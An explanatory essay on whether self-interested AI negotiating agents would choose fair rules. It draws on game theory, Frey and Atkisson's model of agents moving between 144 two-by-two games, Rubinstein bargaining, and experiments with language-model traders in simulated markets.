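# Do self-interested AI agents choose fair protocols?

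## What it means for agents to choose a protocol, and for a protocol to be fair

A protocol is the set of rules under which agents deal with one another. It specifies who may do or say what, when they may do it, and how the result is determined. People usually write these rules, and software follows them. As software agents do more of the bargaining for their owners, some may also help choose the rules. Would agents that care only about their own results choose rules that treat the other side fairly?

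Suppose two companies each leave purchasing to an AI agent. One has 200 surplus laptops and would sell them for anything above $60,000. The other needs 200 laptops and would pay up to $100,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so the agents have $40,000 of gain to divide, but they must first settle how to divide it. They might haggle, trading offers until one accepts. They might each submit one sealed price and split the difference if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. Or one agent might make a single final offer that the other accepts or refuses. If the seller makes a final offer of $99,000, accepting leaves the buyer $1,000 better off, so a buyer that cares only about money accepts.

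This is close to current practice. Amazon now lets companies give agents a budget on its marketplace for business software and authorise some purchases in advance, so that no person has to approve each one, as Shao reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models haggled over the belongings of 69 employees. They struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in ordinary language and "without a prebaked negotiation protocol". But haggling also has rules when it is formally specified. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulates supply-chain bargaining between large language models (LLMs), in which the parties alternate offers until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.

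### Games and protocols

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. The payoff is whatever the player wants, which in the laptop case is money. The two purchasing agents could easily end up in the best-known game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each has a file of supplier prices that would help the other, and both must decide at the same time whether to send the real file or a doctored one. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

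| | B sends the real file | B sends a doctored file |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends the real file** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A sends a doctored file** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better with the doctored file whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B is honest and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were honest. Mutual cheating is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing its own action alone. The game is also a social dilemma, because each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate.

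An escrow service can change the rules by taking both files, checking them, and releasing them only if both are genuine. If either agent cheats, both now get 1, and if both send real files, each gets 3. Sending the real file therefore never leaves an agent worse off than cheating, and leaves it better off when the other agent is also honest. Mutual cheating is still an equilibrium, strictly speaking, because neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone, but neither has a reason to keep cheating. The agents are as selfish as before but are playing a different game, and in this formal sense choosing a protocol is choosing a game. Economists call a lasting set of such rules an institution.

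Stock exchanges have made this kind of switch. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the race for speed among trading firms as a Prisoner's Dilemma. When news changes the value of a share, the fastest firm can trade against its rivals' outdated prices. Every firm therefore pays for speed to avoid being the slow one, and the competition uses up the profits. An exchange can end the race by collecting orders over a short interval and clearing them together at one price, so that arriving a microsecond earlier gives no advantage. The drawback is that no new price can form between auctions.

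### Three meanings of fairness

People can call a protocol "fair" in at least three senses. It may produce an equal outcome, in which the players end up with the same amount. It may be a win–win game, in which a single outcome is every player's first choice. Or it may be symmetric, which means that it puts the players in equal positions regardless of the outcome. If the agents in a symmetric protocol swapped roles, each would have the same moves as before.

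A protocol can have one of these properties and lack the others. If two agents toss a coin for a machine they cannot divide, the protocol is symmetric but the outcome is as unequal as possible. In cut-and-choose, one agent divides a block of computing time in two and the other picks a part. If both value every hour equally, the cutter's best move is to cut it exactly in half, so the outcome is equal although the roles are not. Neither game is win–win, because each agent would most like to get the machine or the larger part.

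A win–win game can still fail on both other counts. Suppose the seller of the laptops alone chooses the delivery day. Its van already passes the buyer's warehouse on Tuesdays, so a Tuesday delivery saves the seller $90 and the buyer $10, while any other day saves neither of them anything. Both rank Tuesday first, but the seller gains nine times as much as the buyer, and the buyer has no say in the choice.

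The exchange of files under the original rules is symmetric and ends in an equal outcome of 1 each, but that outcome is bad for everyone. Equality is easy to achieve if both sides may end up with next to nothing. A win–win game also doesn't guarantee that the players reach the outcome they all like best. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters would both most like to bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt the stag does better to catch a hare alone, so both hunting hares is a second equilibrium.

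Experiments with people support treating fair procedures and fair outcomes as separate. In *Fair Procedures* (2005), Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels found that fairness of procedure is conceptually distinct from fairness of allocation, though linked to it. People also accept a fair procedure in place of a fair allocation. They accepted and rejected proposals in a similar pattern whether the possible proposals included an unbiased lottery or an unbiased allocation. The economists Sugden and Wang note that people may find the same degree of inequality more or less acceptable depending on the procedure that led to it.

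How fair a deal feels is a poor guide to any of the three. In Project Deal, the software picked agents at random to take a turn, and every agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal, so the protocol was symmetric. But in two of the four parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and others the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06.

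### What settles the choice of rules

Frey and Atkisson (2020), in *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes*, built a model of agents that change the games they play, and its parts carry over to any choice of rules. The result depends on which protocols the agents can reach, on what the agents want from a protocol, and on the decision rule that turns their separate preferences into one choice. The laptop sale is enough to see each of them at work. Suppose the agents expect these gains, in thousands of dollars, with haggling wasting some of the $40,000 in delay and sealed prices sometimes failing to overlap:

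| Protocol | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes a final offer | 39 | 1 |
| Buyer makes a final offer | 1 | 39 |
| Haggling | 18 | 18 |
| Sealed prices | 15 | 15 |

Agents can choose only among the protocols they can reach. If the platform supports only final offers, agents can't haggle their way to an even split, however much goodwill they have. Agents may also be able to change only one term of their current arrangement at a time. In that case, they can reach a protocol that differs in several terms only if every step on the way is attractive.

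An agent's preferences over games depend on what it values in their outcomes. A self-interested agent ranks outcomes by its own payoff alone, so the seller's agent and the buyer's agent each want to make the final offer. An agent that cared about the combined gain would also choose a final offer, whichever side made it, because none of the gain is wasted. Only an agent that valued equality for its own sake would turn down a total of 40 for 36 split evenly. In the 2019 preprint of their model, Frey and Atkisson changed only what the agents wanted. Depending on those preferences, win–win games made up 0%, 50% or 100% of the games the agents settled on, compared with 25% of all the games available.

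The decision rule can matter more than either. If the seller's agent decides alone, it chooses the protocol in which it makes the final offer, and gets 39 of the 40. If both agents must consent and haggling is the default, each vetoes the other's final offer, both reject sealed prices, and they haggle to 18 each. If failing to agree on a protocol means no sale, however, the veto protects neither agent, because both gain something under every protocol in the table. Whichever agent gets to propose the protocol on a take-it-or-leave-it basis can then propose the one in which it makes the final offer. Bargaining theory has long treated going first as a source of advantage, and here the agents would compete to go first in proposing the protocol rather than the price.

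In the version with a usable veto, two agents that care nothing for fairness adopt a symmetric protocol and reach an equal outcome. Their fairness is a by-product of other things they wanted. Without the fallback, the same agents with the same preferences end at 39 to 1. A reliably fair agent would keep to even terms in both cases, while these agents are fair when it benefits them. By definition, a purely self-interested agent chooses fair rules only for its own benefit, so no experiment could find otherwise. The open question is how often benefit and fairness coincide, and under what conditions.

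### Rules for self-interested programs

Computer scientists studied how to design such rules long before language models existed. In the mid-1990s, Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* considered programs built by separate, self-interested designers to pursue different goals. They used "protocol" for the rules by which agents reach agreements, including the kinds of deal allowed and the order of offers, and "strategy" for how one agent behaves under those rules. They compared this to chess, where the protocol is the rules for moving the pieces and the strategy is how a player picks the next move. In their account, human engineers from rival companies would agree on the protocol, much as a standards committee does, and then separately write the best strategies they could.

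Zlotkin and Rosenschein listed five attributes that such engineers might look for:

- Efficiency: the agreement wastes nothing, so that no agent could get more without another getting less.
- Stability: no designer gains by building an agent that departs from the agreed strategy.
- Simplicity: the protocol demands little computation and few messages.
- Distribution: the agents need no central decision maker, which could become a bottleneck or fail.
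- Symmetry: the agents do not have to play different roles.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's list of five attributes includes only one of the three meanings of fairness, symmetry, and leaves out equal outcomes. They included symmetry for convenience, because a symmetric protocol is simpler and nobody has to work out which agent takes which role. They did not expect every designer to accept all five attributes, and they warned that some conflict. When they analysed two mechanisms for agents with private information, the stricter one was more stable but less efficient than the more tolerant one.

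Stability is the least obvious of the five, and an auction shows how rules can produce it. Three suppliers could fill an order at a cost of $40, $46 and $55 a unit. If the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid, the $40 supplier has a reason to guess its rivals' costs and bid $45. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, a supplier's own bid affects only whether it wins, so it can do no better than bid its true cost. The buyer then pays $46, and the suppliers don't spend effort guessing each other's costs.

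That guarantee assumes that bidders recognize honesty as their best policy, but not every model bids honestly under such a rule. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction of this kind 30 times with each of two language models. One model bid its exact true value in every trial. The other did so in only one trial, although its bids were close and the item still went to the right bidder every time.

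Today's agent standards don't answer these questions. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which more than 150 organisations have adopted, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. Both are protocols in the engineer's sense, meaning that they specify how messages travel. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that neither makes a negotiation efficient or fair. Aldridge, writing from a finance perspective, finds that agents now have standards for tools, payment and identity, but that none of these determines who gets a scarce resource.

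### The same agents under five exchange rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how much the rules of exchange matter by varying them while holding the agents and their payoffs fixed. Each market had four buyers and four sellers, all played by the same language model, and each could trade one unit per period. The buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. Matching the highest-value buyers with the lowest-cost sellers gives three worthwhile trades, with gains of 70, 45 and 5, so the maximum total gain was 120 per period. Each agent received its own value or cost and the public history of earlier periods, but no information about the maximum gain.

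Chupilkin tested five sets of rules. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed bid or ask, and a clearing rule matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a posted-offer market, sellers post take-it-or-leave-it prices and buyers choose among them. In a posted-bid market, buyers post the prices and sellers choose. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and may accept a standing offer or post a new one. In bilateral bargaining, agents meet in random pairs, each names one price, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Chupilkin ran ten markets of five periods each for every combination of four models and five sets of rules, for a total of 1,000 periods. The table shows the agents' gains as a percentage of the possible 120.

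| Exchange rules | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 2.42 |
| Posted offer | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 1.52 |
| Posted bid | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 1.91 |

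The best and worst rules differed by 32 percentage points, although what the agents wanted stayed the same. Part of the gap comes from random pairing, which wastes some gains even among candid agents because a keen buyer may meet an expensive seller. With these values and costs, candid pairs would achieve about 84% of the possible gains on average. The actual pairs achieved only 56% because their prices often failed to overlap when a trade was possible. Gemini came close to the candid level in pairs, at 81%, but managed only 35% in the continuous double auction. Claude Sonnet, the weakest bargainer in pairs, reached 81% in that auction. No ranking of the models holds across the rules, so it is risky to say how well "AI agents" do under a protocol without naming the model.

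Chupilkin acknowledges that this was a small experiment, with one set of values and short prompts. The models date from 2025. The broad finding is consistent with *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), in which language-model agents paired up in simulated job and school-admission markets. The agents generally reached more stable and more efficient matches under a designed mechanism than when they negotiated freely.

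In *Artificial Institutions*, the side that posted the prices gave most of the gains to the other side. Buyers took 83.7% of the total when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. At competitive prices, which here means between 65 and 70, buyers would have taken 42% to 54%. Chupilkin attributes this to posters making their offers attractive enough for the other side to accept. The result does not overturn the arithmetic of the laptop sale, because four sellers competing for buyers are in a different position from one seller with one final offer. Still, a seller's agent that had pressed for the right to post prices, expecting to profit from it, would have left sellers with only about a sixth of the gains. A self-interested agent should pick the protocol that pays it best, but to know which one that is, it has to predict how all the agents, including itself, will actually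 play.

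## Selfish agents moving between 144 simple games

The agents in Frey and Atkisson's model know every payoff and play every game without mistakes, so the model shows which games selfish agents would pick if they could foresee how each would turn out.

### The games and the moves between them

Every game in the model has two players with two actions each, and therefore four possible outcomes. Each player ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with no ties, and these ranks are the payoffs. One player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so two players can produce 24 × 24 = 576 payoff tables. Each game appears four times among these tables, with its rows or columns in a different order, which leaves 144 distinct games. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024), a paper on software for drawing such games, gives the same count. If games that differ only in which player is which also count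 as the same game, the number falls to 78. The count of 144 suits Frey and Atkisson's model because one of their players has more power than the other.

*TMGBench* (2024), which uses the same 144 games to test strategic reasoning in language models, lists 108 games with one equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none. These counts include only pure equilibria, in which each player settles on a single action. In the 18 games without one, some player always wants to switch, so the players can reach an equilibrium only by choosing their actions at random.

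Two games are neighbours if they differ only in the order of two adjacent ranks for one player (1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4). Each player has three possible swaps, so every game has six neighbours. A swap represents a small change in the rules, such as a fine that turns a player's favourite outcome into its second favourite.

A run of the model goes as follows:

1. The agents play a randomly drawn game. They play its equilibrium, pick at random if it has two, and randomise their actions if it has none.
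2. Whoever earned more becomes the chooser, with ties broken at random.
3. The chooser compares the game with its neighbours and moves to one it prefers.
4. The agents play the new game, and the chooser compares again. When it prefers no neighbour to the current game, that game is an attractor and the run ends.

The chooser wants a game with only one equilibrium, which should be pure and give the chooser its top-ranked outcome. Frey and Atkisson call these three features stability, predictability and efficiency. They use "efficiency" to mean only that the chooser gets what it likes best, although the word usually means that nothing goes to waste. The chooser is indifferent to what the other player gets.

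Whoever wins the first game alone makes every later choice, and ties also go to that player. Frey and Atkisson chose this rule to work against fair results, and they compare it to an industry capturing its regulator. The same two agents play together throughout, unlike in models such as *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (2023), where games spread through a population.

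### Two ways out of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Frey and Atkisson trace a path from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a win–win game to show how agents might change a game step by step. The two purchasing agents that exchange supplier files can follow this path. The table gives their ranks, with A's first.

| Game | Both real | Only A real | Only B real | Both doctored | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
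| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Both doctored |
| After A swaps 3 and 4 | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Both doctored |
| After B swaps 3 and 4 (Stag Hunt) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Both real, or both doctored |
| After A swaps 1 and 2 (win–win) | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | Both real |

Fining A for cheating an honest partner would produce the first swap. A now likes mutual honesty best, but B still gains by cheating, so both still cheat. The same fine on B gives the Stag Hunt, where the agents cheat only if they distrust each other. Compensating A whenever it is honest and B cheats could produce the last swap. A then does better by being honest whatever B does, and B, knowing this, is honest too. Mutual honesty is now the only equilibrium and both players' first choice, so the chooser stops.

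Frey and Atkisson adapted this path from work by the sociologist Bryan Bruns. In *From Tragedy to Win-win*, Bruns (2018) extends the path by one swap. Compensating B as well produces a game he calls Concord, in which each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

But a selfish chooser has little reason to take this path. The first swap leaves both agents cheating, and the second gives up the single equilibrium that the chooser wants. One of the six neighbours of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the chooser everything it wants after a single swap. Suppose A is the chooser and introduces a fine that B alone pays when both files are doctored. If the fine is large enough, mutual cheating becomes B's worst outcome. A still does better to cheat whatever B does, and B's best reply is now to send the real file. A gets its first choice and B gets its third, so A stops there.

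Bruns calls this game Called Bluff and warns that attempts at reform can get stuck in it. The player who gets their best outcome there has no incentive to change the game again, and might have proposed the change in bad faith to get there. A short path leads from the best-known social dilemma to a win–win game, but Frey and Atkisson's selfish agent would leave that path at the start.

### Why the share of win–win games doubles

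Across all the games, the results look much better for the other player. Frey and Atkisson searched the 144 games by computer and found 54 attractors. Of these, 27 (50%) are win–win, compared with 36 (25%) of the full set, although the chooser never looks for a game that is good for both players. Frey and Atkisson call the attractors incidentally fair, meaning that the features the chooser wants tend to occur in the same games as fairness.

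The 50% is a share of games, not of runs. The 54 attractors form one connected region, and a chooser stops at the first one it reaches. If some attractors are easier to reach than others, agents could end up at a win–win game more or less than half the time.

Frey and Atkisson do not derive the doubling, but a short count explains it. The chooser never wants to leave the outcome it ranks first, so that outcome is an equilibrium as long as the other player doesn't want to leave it either. The other player can reach only one alternative by switching its action, and it prefers the chooser's favourite to that alternative in 72 of the 144 games.

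All 36 win–win games are among these 72, because no player wants to leave its own first choice. Win–win games therefore already make up half of the 72.

The chooser also wants the game to have only one equilibrium. In a game with two equilibria, each player's favourite outcome is one of them, so all 18 such games are among the 72. Removing them leaves the 54 attractors. Nine of the 18 are win–win, like the Stag Hunt, and nine are not, like Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Removing them therefore keeps the win–win share at one half, so requiring a single equilibrium does not make the choice fairer.

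The doubling comes entirely from the chooser's need for an outcome that the other player won't abandon. A selfish agent has to consider the other player's interests to some extent if that player can respond. But its favourite outcome only has to be better for the other player than one alternative, which is a much weaker condition than being good for them.

### What the other player gets

In the 54 attractors, the other player, which has no power to choose, gets its best outcome in 27, its second best in 18 and its second worst in 9. It never gets its worst, because it would then switch. The proportions are the same without any choosing, since in the 108 games with one equilibrium a given player gets its best outcome in 54, its second best in 36 and its second worst in 18. The other player's average rank is therefore 3.33 in both sets, where 4 is best, while the chooser's rises from 3.33 to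 4.

Win–win games become more common only because the chooser now always gets its first choice. The other player gets its first choice no more often than in an average game with one equilibrium. The other player may still do better than in the run's first game, since it lost or tied that one.

The size of the gain in fairness also depends on which meaning of fairness one uses:

| | Before choosing | Attractors |
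|---|---|---|
| Win–win games | 36 of 144 (25%) | 27 of 54 (50%) |
| Equal ranks at the equilibrium | 42 of 108 (39%) | 27 of 54 (50%) |
| Symmetric games | 12 of 144 (8%) | 3 of 54 (6%) |

The middle row starts from the 108 games with one equilibrium, because only these have a single result to compare. It rises less than the top row because some ordinary games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, end equally badly or equally well for both players.

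Symmetric protocols become slightly rarer. If a symmetric game has an equilibrium that favours one player, it also has a mirror-image equilibrium that favours the other, and the chooser rejects the game because it has two equilibria. Only three of the twelve symmetric games remain, all win–win. This process therefore does not help an agent that wants equal positions under the rules.

Frey and Atkisson also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same. For two players, it equals the difference between their payoffs divided by twice their sum, so ranks of 4 and 2 give 0.17. Based on the counts above, the average at equilibrium falls from about 0.063 in all games to 0.052 in the attractors. That drop of 0.011 fits their plot, whose scale ends at 0.012. The improvement is modest and much less striking than a doubling, but equilibria in these small games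 are already fairly equal before agents move between them.

### More actions and more players

The same count works for larger games. If two players have k actions each, there are k² outcomes, and the chance that both rank the same one first is 1/k². The chooser's favourite is an equilibrium if the other player likes it best among the k outcomes they can reach, which happens in 1/k of all games. Dividing 1/k² by 1/k shows that 1/k of the attractors are win–win.

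With n players and two actions each, there are 2^n outcomes. A game is win–win if all the other n − 1 players share the chooser's favourite outcome, so the share of win–win games is 2^(−n(n−1)). For the favourite to be an equilibrium, each of the other players only has to prefer it to one alternative. This has probability 2^(−(n−1)) for all of them together. The win–win share among attractors is therefore 2^(−(n−1)²). As before, requiring a single equilibrium removes games but doesn't change this share.

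| Players | Actions each | Win–win share of all games | Win–win share of attractors | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 512 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1 in 33.6 million | 32 |

As the number of players grows, selfish choice multiplies the share of win–win games by a larger factor, but the share itself falls sharply. With six players, it is close to zero even after a 32-fold increase.

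Frey and Atkisson likewise limit their finding to a small number of agents facing a small number of choices. They report that the difference in Gini coefficients quickly becomes negligible as players are added. Attractors of any kind also become rarer, making up 37.5% of games with two players and, by the same counting, about 14% with three. Frey and Atkisson suggest that this arithmetic may help explain why pairs are so common in social life and why large organisations are prone to capture by a few. That is a big step from games with randomly assigned payoffs, and the counting is the only evidence for it from the model.

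Two details in Frey and Atkisson's paper need correcting. They give the share of win–win games as 2^(−n²), which is one in sixteen for two players, although they count one in four. Their formula is the chance that all n players rank first one particular outcome, specified in advance. Since the players could agree on any of the 2^n outcomes, the correct share is 2^n times larger, or 2^(−n(n−1)). That is one in four for two players and just under one in a billion for six, which matches the paper's text. Frey and Atkisson also write that win–win games become rare "much more quickly" as a fraction of attractors than as a fraction of all games. They actually become rare more slowly as a fraction of attractors, which is why the multiplier grows.

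When the two players have different numbers of actions, the multiplier equals the number of actions open to the other player. If the chooser has two actions and the other player has ten, the win–win share rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2. If the numbers are reversed, it rises only to 1 in 10. If the other player has only one action, the share doesn't rise, because the chooser has no response to worry about. For example, a selfish seller has to take a purchasing agent's interests into account if the agent can turn to several other suppliers, but not if it is locked into a single contract.

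### When one side's gain is the other's loss

All these figures assume that every combination of rankings is equally likely, as if the players' interests were unrelated. Two agents that work for the same company probably agree more often than this assumption implies, and two rivals less often.

In the extreme case, the two players rank the outcomes in exactly opposite order, so the chooser's best outcome is the other player's worst. The other player does better by switching to any other action, so that outcome is never an equilibrium and no such game can be an attractor, however many actions each player has. Six of the 144 games are of this kind.

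The chooser in the model can escape games of pure conflict by swapping ranks until the two players' interests overlap. Real agents may not have that option. Once the laptop buyer and seller have committed to a sale and only the price is open, every dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses. Changing the rules can move the price, but if it can't create anything else the players value, it won't produce fairness as a side effect of self-interest. Agents would first have to bring in something they value differently, such as the delivery day.

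### Agents that care about each other

In the 2019 preprint, the share of win–win games was 0% when agents wanted to outdo each other and 100% when they favoured the group's total. Frey and Atkisson describe these as very weak social preferences, which matter only when other things are equal.

In the 27 attractors that are not win–win, the other player gets its second or third choice. One or two swaps in that player's ranks turn any of these games into a win–win game, and the chooser keeps its first choice throughout. A selfish chooser is indifferent to these swaps, so it would make them all if it had the slightest goodwill toward the other player, or the opposite ones if it had the slightest spite.

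Frey and Atkisson argue from results like these that if the most selfish agents reach outcomes that are good for others, agents with some concern for others should be at least as likely to do so. This holds when a single agent makes the choice and considers others only to break ties. It is false as a general rule, and road traffic is a counterexample.

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied networks in which some drivers minimise their own travel time and others also count the delay they cause. If every driver is altruistic, traffic flows as well as possible, but a mixture of selfish and altruistic drivers can make traffic worse than if there were no altruists. Brown's worst cases all have three parallel routes, and a small example of that kind shows what goes wrong.

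Fifty drivers from the north can take a bridge or a back road that always takes 19 minutes. Fifty from the south can take the same bridge or a ring road that always takes 11. Crossing the bridge takes 0.2 minutes for every car on it. If everyone is selfish, 55 cars end up on the bridge and every trip takes 11 minutes. If the northern drivers become altruists, they also count the delay they cause others. With 50 southern cars on the bridge, a northern driver would need 10 minutes to cross and would delay the others by 10 minutes in total. Those 20 minutes exceed the 19 on the back road, so the northern drivers all take the back road. Southern trips then drop to 10 minutes, but northern trips rise to 19, and the average goes from 11 minutes to 14.5.

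Brown proved that altruism can do the most harm when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time can then be up to 1.5 times what it would be with only selfish drivers. Selfishness does less damage on such roads, raising total travel time to at most 4/3 of the minimum possible. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, found that worst-case inefficiency grows with altruism in some congestion and cost-sharing games, stays the same in another class, and shrinks in a simple kind of congestion game.

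These are worst cases under fixed rules, so they don't show that considerate agents would usually choose worse protocols. But they do show that making some agents less selfish can do harm. Mixtures of selfish and considerate agents are realistic, since companies will configure their agents differently, and a considerate agent may just let a selfish one take more.

### One chooser, and ranks instead of amounts

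The figure of 50% also depends on the decision rule. Frey and Atkisson's published results cover only the case in which one agent makes every decision, though they mention a randomly selected chooser and a majority vote as possible extensions. Suppose the agents take turns, and the process ends only when neither wants to move. Each agent wants to keep moving until the game has a single equilibrium that gives it its own first choice, so the process can end only at the 27 win–win attractors. The share rises from 50% to 100%, although the agents are as selfish as before. They could take a long time to stop, because each may undo the other's changes.

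Requiring consent can also keep agents from reaching a better game. If both agents must gain from every step, they never leave the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though a game that is best for both is three swaps away. Of the six neighbouring games, two leave both players at rank 2, two raise one player to 3, and two raise one player to 4, so at least one player always stays at 2. To reach the game that is best for both, the agents would have to agree on all three swaps as a package.

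Another problem is that ranks don't show how a game became win–win. Suppose the chooser's favourite outcome gives the other player $20, while the other player's own favourite would give it $30. The chooser can reverse that ranking by raising the $20 to $35, or by attaching a $15 fee to the other player's favourite, which cuts the $30 to $15. In the model, both changes are the same swap and lead to the same win–win game. But with the fee, the other player still gets $20 and has lost a better option. A powerful agent could make a protocol "win–win" in this sense just by making every alternative worse for the other player.

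Even without coercion, a shared first choice can be worth far more to one side, as the Tuesday delivery was to the laptop seller. The Gini figures have the same weakness, since they treat ranks as amounts of money. The model also leaves out ties, which are common when agents care about only a few features of a deal. According to *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games*, allowing ties raises the number of distinct games from 78 to 726, if swapping the players doesn't count as a new game.

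The attractors last only as long as the rules that support them. Bruns points out that swaps can be reversed, so a Stag Hunt can turn back into a Prisoner's Dilemma if violations become harder to detect or penalties weaken. The model doesn't include such reversals, and its agents never misjudge a game. The language models in Chupilkin's markets did much worse than perfect traders, so a real agent might stop at a game that only looks like an attractor.

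Frey and Atkisson acknowledge much of this. They note that real choices are numerous and poorly defined, that information is limited, and that their results hold only for a narrow class of games. They also propose testing what people actually want from a game by letting pairs play two neighbouring games and choose which to play again. The model also requires both players to act at the same time, which matters a great deal for negotiation. It can't represent a protocol in which one agent makes an offer and the other responds, so it can't include the right to make the final offer, which was the right worth most to the laptop agents.

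## Choosing who makes the first offer in a negotiation

When only the price is left to negotiate, two agents have exactly opposed interests in the protocol. Frey and Atkisson's model has no attractors in that case, and its agents never take turns. Bargaining theory covers both this case and turn-taking, and much of it concerns the value of making the first offer. The laptop sale, with $40,000 of gain to divide, can serve as the example again.

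### A final offer and alternating offers

Economists study the single take-it-or-leave-it offer as the ultimatum game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a version in which one player proposes how to split 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If both players are selfish, the predicted offer is 1 token, but people typically offer 40 to 50.

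The prediction also requires the offer to be final. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, doubt that bargainers can often commit to a final offer. A buyer can ignore a "final" offer if the seller would rather make another one than lose the sale. Software might make the commitment more believable, for example if the platform accepts only one offer per sale.

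Without such a commitment, the agents can keep trading offers. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses this protocol with no limit on the number of rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures each player's patience. A player with δ = 0.9 values $100 in the next round as much as $90 now. δ can also represent risk instead of impatience. If each refusal carries a 10% chance that the talks collapse, a deal one round later is also worth only 90% as much.

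The solution follows from what each player could get by refusing. Let x be player 1's share when it proposes, and y player 2's share when it proposes. If player 2 refuses, it can propose in the next round and get y, which is worth δ₂y today. Player 1 therefore offers δ₂y and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives the first mover's share:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

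The other player accepts at once, since waiting would gain it nothing.

| Seller's δ | Buyer's δ | Seller's share if it moves first | Seller's share if it moves second | Value of moving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 33% | $13,333 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% | $2,105 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 91% | 82% | $3,636 |

Moving first is worth little when both players are patient or exchange offers quickly. If a day's delay costs each agent 10%, moving first is worth $2,105 when they exchange one offer a day and about $1.50 when they exchange one a minute. Differences in patience matter far more than the order of moves. In the bottom row, the patient seller gets at least 82% whoever moves first.

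The formula gives a single answer only under certain conditions. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) shows that any division can be a Nash equilibrium if players may rely on threats they would not carry out. Rubinstein's solution excludes such threats by requiring each player's plan to remain optimal after every possible sequence of offers.

The smallest possible price change also matters. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, if players must divide a dollar into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, even without empty threats. They judged that bargainers usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than delays, but software agents could easily do the reverse. At 10% a day, a one-second delay costs the laptop agents at most about 5 cents, so if they quote prices in whole dollars, the theory no longer predicts a particular price.

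Identical rules for both sides can also produce extreme results when delay costs a fixed amount per round. Suppose waiting costs the seller $10 a round and the buyer $11. In Rubinstein's solution, because the seller's cost is $1 lower, it gets the whole $40,000 if it moves first and all but $10 if the buyer moves first.

With three or more players, the protocol must also specify who proposes after a refusal. Ray compares two rules, assuming that players are equally patient and ignore past offers. With three players and δ = 0.5, the proposer gets half if whoever refuses proposes next, but two-thirds if the next proposer is chosen at random. If players can respond to past offers, many other divisions become possible, including wasteful ones.

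### Which protocol a selfish agent picks

An agent that chooses the protocol alone still gives itself the final offer, because it would get less from alternating offers, even if it made the first one.

If both agents must consent to a change of protocol, neither can improve on the default. Suppose both have δ = 0.5 and the default is alternating offers with the buyer first, which gives the seller $13,333. The seller wants to move first, but the buyer vetoes the change because the buyer would lose exactly what the seller would gain. When the protocols waste nothing, a consent rule is therefore only as fair as its default.

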